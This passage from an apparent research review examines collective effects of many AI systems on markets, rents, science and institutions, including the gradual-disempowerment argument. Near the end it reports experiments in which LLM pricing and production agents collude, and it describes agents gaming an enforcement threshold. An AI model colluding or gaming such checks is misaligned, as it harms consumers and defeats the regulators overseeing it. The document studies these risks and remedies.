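In that April 2025 document, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also saw possible benefits, as AI might improve firms' risk management and more customised investments might make portfolios less alike. Kohli's simulation casts some doubt on the second benefit, because more personal views reduced crowding in individual shares but raised market-wide tail selling by about 6%. The committee said that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread, and planned to monitor it through surveys, supervisors and conversations with traders.

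A year later, the committee still judged that firms had not deployed AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. The Bank also told a parliamentary committee that it was simulating herding, and denied that it was waiting to see what happened.

As part of that work, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare them with rule-based agents, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, and see whether they amplify stress. This could fill an important gap in Kohli's study, which used only rule-based agents.

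The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and said that having a human approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) in Reuters called the speech a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

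The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has concentrated on monitoring. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a survey with 28 responses, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected data on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half collected any AI monitoring data annually, and none did so more often. The FSB also found little empirical evidence so far that such correlations affect markets, but with so little data, an effect could easily go unnoticed. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, which asks, among other things, whether the practices are flexible enough for newer types of AI (FSB, 2026).

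### Missing data and pooled totals

A supervisor who tried to follow the six steps today would get stuck on the first two because no one has reliable data on how much money AI agents control, which risk rules they follow, or which orders they place without human approval. The FSB acknowledged in 2025 that direct indicators, such as stress-test results, were not available. It suggested substitutes, including counting the institutions that use each pre-trained model and looking for statistical links between AI use and market movements. As an example of such a link, the FSB cites a 2024 paper that found changes in trading volume and price swings during ChatGPT outages.

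The number of institutions using each model may be a poor guide to market-wide selling. Kohli simulated 240 markets with varied settings and used data from the first half of each to forecast tail selling in the second. In the markets held back for testing, provider concentration explained none of the variation in tail selling. The correlation between agents' trades explained only 1%, because correlation does not measure how much money is moving. An index that combined the variability of agents' total daily trades with market volatility and price impact explained 56%. The simulated markets all share Kohli's assumptions, so this is not yet evidence about real markets, but it suggests that supervisors should ask for total trades as well as lists of models.

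Firms cannot simply hand over their clients' trades, but they can reveal a total without revealing its parts. *Secure aggregation* does this with random numbers that cancel out. Suppose that on one day platform A's agents sell $40 million of shares, B's buy $10 million and C's sell $70 million. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

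| Platform | True net sales | Secret numbers | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +317 + 85 | 442 |
| B | −10 | −317 + 642 | 315 |
| C | 70 | −85 − 642 | −657 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The supervisor learns that the platforms sold $100 million in total, but the individual reports are meaningless. To protect single clients as well, the system adds a little random noise to the total, a method called *differential privacy*.

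Totals are also enough to calculate the effective number of decision-makers, N. Each platform rescales each client's trades to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the system adds them up each day. If S is the daily total for n clients and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of clients, the average of S² over many days is n + n(n − 1)ρ, and N is n² divided by that average. With 1,000 clients and an average S² of 500,000, N is 2.

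The noise matters less as the number of clients grows. Under the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error in N was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million. Using the noisy total to decide each day whether to cap trading is harder. The noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days with 100,000 clients, but on no extra days with 10 million.

The method still relies on platforms to identify their agents' trades and report them honestly. A total also doesn't show why the agents sold, so a supervisor who sees that they sold together would still have to ask the platforms which rules they were following. The supervisor would also need separate totals for each company's shares to detect crowding in a single company.

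## Assessing slow effects on institutions and populations

A supervisor with pooled trading data can see within a day that many agents sold together. Effects that build over years, such as changes in what people believe or what scientists study, are much harder to evaluate. AI systems can change the people and data that evaluators later use to judge those systems, and eventually almost everyone has used such systems or been influenced by them.

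The standards people use to judge AI systems can also change. Großmann gives the example of people becoming more willing to let AI act on its own as they get used to it. People surveyed at that point might approve of systems they would once have rejected. An evaluator can record what people want before a system launches and use that as a second standard, although people will have good reasons for some later changes of mind.

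### Switching a system off may not undo its effects

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly gave 4,965 active US users of the social network X either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving users in the other direction had no comparable effect.

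One likely reason is that the algorithm led users to follow different accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. An evaluator who had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it did not influence opinion. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms took this approach and found no political effects. According to Nature Asia, they could not show whether early exposure had already shaped users' views.

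In the X experiment, people who were using the chronological feed beforehand may differ from other users, which could explain part of the asymmetry. Both groups also read posts by people who had used the algorithm for years, so comparing the groups cannot show the algorithm's effect on public debate as a whole.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts often make the predicted outcome less likely, because drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy.

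Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. They distinguish this from a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

A version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict repayment for two equally large groups of borrowers. Without the model's influence, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. The model predicts repayment of 50% plus θ for the first group and 50% minus θ for the second. The bank offers better terms to people with higher predicted repayment, so actual repayment is 70% plus 0.2θ in the first group and 30% minus 0.2θ in the second.

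| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for all (θ = 0) | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable (θ = 25 points) | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal (θ = 33 points) | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model, meaning only the one that minimises the bank's prediction error, exaggerates the difference between the groups. This pushes their repayment rates further apart and makes each borrower's behaviour easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. The second group repays least often under the optimal model, so an evaluator who cares about borrowers has to measure outcomes for them separately from prediction error.

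An evaluator can easily check stability by collecting current data, retraining the model and seeing whether the new version does any better. Optimality is harder to check because current data do not show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average, so no accuracy test would reveal that the model has lowered the second group's repayment from 30% to 25%.

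### Several predictors retraining together

Suppose several apps predict the monthly rent of a standard flat. Landlords consult all of them, then set the rent at $1,000 plus 0.3 times the sum of the predictions. Each month, every app retrains on the latest rent and predicts that next month's rent will be the same. The rent before launch is $1,000, so each app's first prediction is $1,000.

| Months after launch | One app | Two apps | Three apps | Four apps |
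|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 19.6 | 27.1 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 46.9 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 24.9 | 68.6 | 321.5 |
| Eventually | 14.3 | 25 | 100 | no limit |

If n apps all predict p, the rent settles when p = 10 + 0.3np, which gives p = 10/(1 − 0.3n). With four apps, the formula gives an impossible rent of −50, and the actual rent never settles but rises by a growing amount each month. If any one of the four were the only app, the rent would settle at 14.3, so an evaluator who tested each one alone would pass them all. In practice, the rise would stop when tenants ran out of money, just as buyers would eventually stop a market fall with a loop gain above 1.

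With two apps, the rent settles at 25. Both apps then predict it perfectly, although it is two and a half times what it was before they launched.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) generalises this calculation using a table, the reflexivity matrix, with a row and a column for each predictor. Each entry gives the most that a change in one predictor's model can move another's best model. The table's *spectral radius* is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks with each round of retraining. In the rent example, every entry is 0.3 and the spectral radius for n apps is 0.3n, so it passes 1 when the fourth app is added.

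Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that retraining always settles if the spectral radius is below 1, provided that each predictor retrains exactly and its objective curves upwards strongly enough to have a single best model. Above 1, no general guarantee is possible, though some systems may still settle. The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. If each of four apps influenced only the next one in a ring, by 0.6, the spectral radius would be 0.6 and they would settle. An older test, which combines all the influences into one total, gives 1.2 for this ring, which is too high to guarantee stability.

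The entries are hard to estimate from records. If two apps raise their predictions in the same month, one may have influenced the other, or both may have reacted to a new factory in town. An evaluator who could change one app's predictions in randomly chosen districts would have better evidence.

The speed of retraining can matter too. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that several predictors of the same outcome can move from stability to chaos if they update too aggressively. Slower updating helps most when predictions are self-defeating, as they can be with commute times, an example from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). It would not stop the growth in rent in the case of the four rent apps. If each app moved only halfway to the latest rent every month, long-run growth would fall from 20% to 10% a month.

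### Is AI narrowing science?

Scientists who use AI may do better individually while science as a whole explores less. In the largest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find 310,957 papers that applied AI among 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

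To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then took samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest point. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data.

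Hao and colleagues conclude that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If scientists wrote the AI papers on top of their usual work, science as a whole would cover at least as many topics as before. Showing that AI narrowed science would require evidence about what those scientists would otherwise have studied. Most of the AI papers also used older methods, such as image classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about today's language models.

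Other studies point in both directions:

- *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics.
- *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top 10% for new combinations of existing knowledge.
- Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. These were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from.

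The novelty result is compatible with the other two. A thousand papers could each combine a disease and a method nobody had combined before, and still all be about the same disease. Measuring papers individually therefore cannot rule out that the papers together cover a narrower range of topics.

The clearest evidence of broadening comes from July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. Since everyone got the structures at once, individual scientists' decisions to adopt AI cannot explain the change. The finding also fits the data pattern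 that Hao and colleagues observed. AI tools may draw scientists towards well-studied topics when they need existing data, and away from those topics when they supply missing data.

### When the measure creates the trend

Experiments suggest that AI use somewhat narrows the range of what people write. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies of creative work, which found that AI use made people's output slightly more alike. Trends on real platforms are harder to interpret because so much else changes over the same years.

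*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines an earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit. The earlier study used a model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then averaged the similarity between pairs of comments. It found that conservatives' comments became more alike than expected after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed much less.

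This measure rises with comment length, regardless of content. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to 10 words in one version and 150 in another. Average similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times the effect in the original study. The average length of conservatives' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped falling. Measured similarity followed the same pattern, which looked like a break in the trend.

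Liu and Shu checked this with a placebo test, in which they replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, drawn from all groups and months. These unrelated comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance.

An evaluator can adapt this test to other slow trends by keeping only the factor suspected of distorting the result, such as length, and scrambling everything else. If most of the effect remains, it is probably an artefact. Corrections for such factors also need checking, because one common correction reversed the result of a well-known experiment in which AI help really had made stories more alike.

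Even with better measures, it is hard to infer long-run change from short experiments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han et al., 2026) lists the connection between the two among the open questions for societies of people and AI. A seven-week trial can show which way a system pushes people, but the effect may fade or compound over ten years.

### Could people gradually lose influence?

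Some researchers worry about a slow change much larger than narrower science. In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described companies that automate their management one step at a time, trade mainly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch called such a development a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever companies take part. If one company stops, another takes its place. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The argument has four premises:

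1. AI will be able to do most of the work for which companies, governments and cultural organisations now need people, at lower cost.
2. Competition favours organisations that hand over more of this work and more of their decisions, so those that hold back shrink or follow.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
4. As this need declines, people will lose influence faster than they can use laws, elections or public pressure to protect it.

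If all four are true, institutions could end up neglecting human interests even though no AI system ever disobeyed its owner.

On the first premise, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so this gap is more a reason to expect a delay than to reject the premise. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, adds that institutions can weaken well before AI has fully replaced human work.

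Pace matters most for the second premise. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. A new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. If AI-run organisations produced 1% of economic output and their output grew 20% a year faster than everyone else's, they would produce half of the total after about 25 years. If organisational obstacles cut that advantage to 5%, reaching half would take about 94 years.

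Defenders of the argument can reply that this delays the change without altering its direction. Companies also have an incentive to remove whatever slows them down, just as simulated users copied whichever agents scored best. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some obstacles too, for example by making drug testing faster. So they disagree with Critch and Kulveit partly about whether institutions can use the extra time to adapt.

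Another objection to the second premise is that companies need customers, so a company that neglects people will lose their business. Critch's scenario avoids this by having companies sell to one another. That would require purchasing power to move away from households, which could still own the companies through shares and pensions. Ownership may not give households real control, however, because AI systems may make decisions too quickly for shareholders to follow.

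Pensioners are a counterexample to a strong version of the third premise. Few of them work or serve in the army, but governments pay close attention to them because they vote. Supporters of the premise can point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, many of which respond poorly to their citizens. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. The comparison suggests that existing rights can sometimes survive a loss of economic bargaining power.

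The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Reform may be difficult for anyone acting alone, since a country that restrains its companies could lose business to one that does not, as in the ten-system case. People might also become so used to AI making decisions that they no longer object. Whether that counts as a harm depends on whether the evaluator judges it by people's earlier values or their later ones.

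No study has measured the whole process, so the argument is a reason to watch for it rather than evidence that it is happening. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 24% chance, which is high for an outcome that might be permanent. Evaluators can still track the individual premises by recording how many decisions organisations make without human approval, whether organisations that limit their use of AI lose market share, and whether a department could run for a week without its AI systems.

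### What European law requires companies to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, they must assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and the protection of children. The companies must reduce the risks they find, undergo an independent audit every year and publish reports on the results.

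The EU's AI Act has imposed similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models since August 2025. They must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely, for example through effects on public health, security or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

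Under both laws, each company mainly assesses its own service or model. The rent apps show why this can miss the combined effect. Two apps together raise the rent by 15. If each provider assesses its app as if it were the only one in the market, each reports an increase of 4.3, for a total of 8.6. If each instead calculates how far the rent would fall if it withdrew and its rival stayed, each reports 10.7, for a total of 21.4. With four apps, rents never settle, yet the first method produces four reports of a modest, stable effect. Finding the combined effect requires modelling all the apps together.

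The Digital Services Act contains some tools that apply across companies. The European Board for Digital Services, working with the Commission, publishes an annual report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. When a significant risk concerns several large platforms, the Commission can invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct. Approved researchers can request data from platforms and could in principle compare data from several of them. But an annual report based largely on individual companies' assessments may miss a risk that arises only from the combination of their systems, because no single company may have reported it.

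The voluntary code of practice for the AI Act (2025) lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider that follows the code should consider them. It will usually lack the data to do this well, because it cannot see how customers use its rivals' models. The size thresholds leave another gap, since four small rent apps would probably fall below all of them even though together they could destabilise a housing market.

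Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise conclude that the AI Act and similar frameworks offer only limited tools for assessing aggregate effects on institutions. They give the example of a government agency that invites public comments on its plans. The agency has learned to treat a clear, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once AI helps everyone write such letters, the agency can misjudge public opinion even if every letter is genuine and breaks no rule. A provider that examined its own model's letters would find nothing wrong. The agency might find the problem by interviewing a random sample of the letter writers and comparing what they know and want with what it had inferred from their letters.

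## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Once an evaluator has measured a bad combined outcome, people will ask who is responsible. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular system, but this test fails when many systems contribute. Suppose 47 of the 50 agents in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues crowd onto one road, so that each trip takes 95.2 minutes. Removing any one of the 47 saves the other 46 only 1.6 minutes each, so every owner can truthfully say that the jam would have happened anyway.

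Adding up the individual contributions instead overstates the loss. Compared with an even split, the 50 agents lose 1,549 minutes in total. If one of the 47 had taken the other road, the loss would have been 138 minutes smaller. Multiplying this by 47 gives 6,467 minutes, more than four times the actual loss.

### Dividing the harm

The *Shapley value* divides the total harm among the systems so that their shares add up exactly to the total. Each system's share is the harm it adds when the systems are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

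Suppose agents A, B and C send 8, 6 and 4 requests a second to a server that can handle 10. Together they send 18, so 8 fail.

| Order of arrival | Failures added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

The averages add up to 8. Testing each agent alone would have found no failures, while removing each in turn would have attributed 8, 6 and 4 failures to them, or 18 in all. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never changes the total gets nothing, and a party's share of two totals combined is the sum of its shares of each.

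An owner's share of the harm is not its share of the blame, however, because the calculation ignores whether the owner could foresee the overload, used the server first or was handling emergency calls. The shares also depend on what would replace an absent system, so each owner will argue for the replacement that lowers its own share. If C's users would otherwise have sent the same four requests by hand, the server has a load of 4 before any agent arrives, and the shares become 5 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C.

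The number of calculations also grows quickly. Thirty systems can form more than a billion groups. Most will never have operated on their own, so the evaluator needs a simulation to estimate their results. In practice, researchers sample some of the possible orders.

Even a correct division may not point to a remedy. The 47 agents on the crowded road all behave alike and so get equal shares, but the best solution moves 22 of them and leaves the other 25. Profits can also mislead, since the model that led prices up in Lee's markets earned the least of the three that settled. It is often more useful to ask which change would improve the result and who can make it.

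### When one owner runs every component

A company that runs all the components can change what each one optimises. A standard tool is the *difference reward*, which *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G(z) is the collective score, and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score without component i. Component i's actions do not affect the second term, so any action that raises its own reward raises the collective score by the same amount.

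Suppose a company sends 100 vans down Pigou's two roads. The first road always takes 60 minutes, and the second takes 0.6 minutes for each van on it. Difference rewards score a van on its own time plus the 0.6 minutes it adds to the trip of each other van on the second road. The fiftieth van to take the second road scores 30 + 29.4 = 59.4 minutes, which is less than the 60 it would score on the first. The fifty-first would score 60.6, so it takes the first road. The vans split evenly, and the average trip falls from about 60 minutes to 45.

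*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this method requires either the full scoring formula or a simulator that the company can reset. The rewards may also add up to more than the collective score. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which total 15. The mismatch does not change which actions are best, but it matters if the company uses the rewards to divide a budget.

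A system can stay stuck in a worse outcome even when its components' rewards are aligned. Suppose two components score 8 if both use a new data format, 0 if both use the old one, and −12 if they differ. If they start with the old format, switching only one lowers the score from 0 to −12, so the owner has to switch both at once.

A company that already has a local measure for each component can check whether it meets a condition that *COSAC* (2026) calls *factoredness*. A measure meets this condition if it ranks any two of a component's actions in the same order as the team's score does when the other components' actions stay fixed. A search tool's measure that awards points for every document found fails this test if extra documents lead the writing component to produce a worse answer.

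In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) trained local rewards to come close to this condition in five systems that combine language models with other tools. They sampled two outputs from a component, ran the rest of the system on each, and trained the local reward to prefer the output that led to the better final result. They then improved one component at a time, keeping a new setting only if it raised the whole system's score on a small validation set.

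| Task | Before optimisation | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code generation | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for product recommendation and code generation they did not calculate the gain against the highest competing score. Using the highest competing score for every task lowers the average to 10.6%.

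The learned rewards identified the output that was better for the whole system 78% of the time. GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the same outputs and was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The final check on the whole system is still important because the learned rewards were wrong about one time in five.

### When the owners are independent

Nobody can retrain every system when they belong to different owners. The remaining options are to put a price on externalities, limit the information that systems share, make the systems more varied, redesign the market, or enforce rules.

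The choice of remedy depends partly on whether the bad outcome is an equilibrium. If it is, as with the ten systems at the start, the remedy has to change the payoffs. The 47 agents on the crowded road are not in equilibrium, so a toll would only add to a strong incentive to switch that they already do not respond to.

Changing what such agents see is more promising. Warning a minority of them shortened trips, but warning 15 agents in a group of 20 raised the average trip from 71 to 80 minutes, so the number warned matters. Private random numbers similarly spread some agents across servers, and staged trading reduced simultaneous sales in simulated financial markets.

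Redesigning the market may help when some agents have more power than others. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. Ideally, no user would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need separate protection. The paper gives no experimental results for the scheme.

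### What a toll does and who pays it

A toll can bring independent drivers to the same even split on Pigou's roads, where a trip takes 60 minutes on the first and 60x on the second if a share x of drivers use it. At that split, an extra driver on the second road delays the others by a total of 60 × 1/2 = 30 minutes. With a toll worth 30 minutes on that road, drivers have no reason to switch when

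60x + 30 = 60,

which gives x = 1/2. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45.

But no driver is better off until the operator returns the revenue. Half of the drivers still travel for 60 minutes, and the other half travel for 30 but pay a toll worth another 30. The whole gain goes to the operator as toll revenue, which averages 15 minutes' worth per driver. Refunding it equally would make every driver better off by that amount.

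Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, proved that on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, tolls equal to the delay each driver causes never reduce the combined cost of time and tolls, and can increase it. In the Braess network, such tolls cut the average trip from 80 minutes to 64.7, but time and toll together are equivalent to 90 minutes on every route. Tolling only the shortcut, at the equivalent of 25 minutes or more, would send everyone back to the 65-minute routes, so nobody would pay the toll. Cole and colleagues also showed that when travel times are linear and tolls are not refunded, no set of tolls does better than removing roads.

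The right toll in dollars depends on who uses the road. According to *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021), it equals the delay a driver causes multiplied by the average value that drivers on that road place on their time. Suppose half of Pigou's drivers value an hour at $40 and half at $10. The first group takes the faster road and pays a $20 toll, while the second group keeps to the slower road. Refunding the revenue equally would give every driver $10.

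*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax set below the external cost leaves part of the externality unpriced. But an inexact toll can still achieve much of the possible gain. In Pigou's example, a toll worth 15 or 45 minutes cuts the average trip to 48.75 minutes, which achieves three quarters of that gain. A toll worth 60 minutes empties the second road and eliminates the gain.

### Written rules and enforced rules

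Authorities usually deal with collusion through rules. *Institutional AI* tested whether language models obey such rules in a market with two firms and two products. Each firm's model repeatedly chose how much of each product to make, and the firms could collude by each specialising in one product. Some runs had no rules, while in others the prompt prohibited the models from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output.

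A third set of runs used a *governance graph*, a published map of the states a firm can be in and the conditions for moving between them. Software outside the models monitored the firms' output and could move a firm from active to warned, fined or suspended. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum, and firms could regain good standing. Each condition had 90 runs, divided among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

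| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity of collusion (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition alone made little difference on average, and mean severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini.

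The sanctions were meant to satisfy the condition pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If colluding adds $300 and the chance of a sanction is 25%, the sanction must cost at least $1,200. The threat alone did not produce good behaviour. The software took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, an average of almost five per run.

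The reduction in the severity score may overstate the benefit to customers because the score uses the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the software penalised. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping total output low. The firms' profits fell by 16%, but fines may explain part of that, so consumer surplus would have been a better check. Each round, the firms under enforcement also received a notice with their status and advice to diversify, which might have had some effect even without the fines.

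Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, provides some evidence that financial penalties can work without such notices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices under a prompt that tended to produce high ones:

| Remedy | Price index | Runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
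| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The agents that paid damages were shown only their reduced profits, not the rule behind them. The third seller worked best, although its prices centred on the old Nash price and did not aggressively undercut the others. The last row uses a new Nash price that takes this seller into account. However, the agents' prices ended up below that level, and someone would have to run the extra shop. Garra treats the results as exploratory because they come from one model and seven runs per remedy.

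### Testing the remedy

A remedy changes the market, so the evaluator should repeat the original measurement with the same welfare measure and baseline. The results should cover people outside the area the remedy targets. One example is New York City's congestion toll, introduced in January 2025. NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* reports that cars pay $9 a day to enter the zone at peak hours, and that researchers compared the city's traffic with that of five similar cities.

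Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, found that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads leading to it, even though the toll could have pushed traffic onto other roads. Untolled trips saved less time each, but were so numerous that they accounted for most of the total benefit to drivers. An evaluator who measured only the zone would have missed most of this benefit, and could also have missed any harm elsewhere.

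Other changes made at the same time can still distort the comparison. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) studied the toll's effect on ambulances. A fire department order to take patients to the nearest hospital made the standard comparison unreliable, so they used one based on the zone's boundary. They found little sign that the toll had shifted problems to neighbouring areas.

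The evaluator should also let the systems adapt to the remedy, and reward some of them for finding loopholes. In the governance-graph experiment, one condition for recovering from a fine was a concentration score of 0.65 or less. The score is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so a market split 77–23 between two firms would pass. Other signals might still catch the firms, but *Institutional AI* recommends testing for this kind of threshold gaming.

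A remedy can also fail when something else changes. Adding the previous day's travel times to the traffic warning shortened trips, but adding them to the tip without the warning lengthened the average trip from 64 minutes to 80.

Before launch, the evaluator should write down what result would lead to withdrawing the remedy. For the 30-minute toll, the rule could be to withdraw it if the average trip is still above 52 minutes after three months, or if any group's travel time plus toll, minus its refund, is worth more than 60 minutes. Without a rule like this, the people who designed the remedy can keep asking for more time.

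### When the evaluator is mistaken or captured

These remedies give a lot of power to whoever estimates the harm and sets the toll. That body can make mistakes, and the companies it supervises may gain influence over it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that no single party may be able to observe the whole system, and that combining everyone's preferences can overwhelm a central coordinator. They cite a traffic model in which planners who directly controlled most vehicles could not both satisfy individual drivers and withstand competition.

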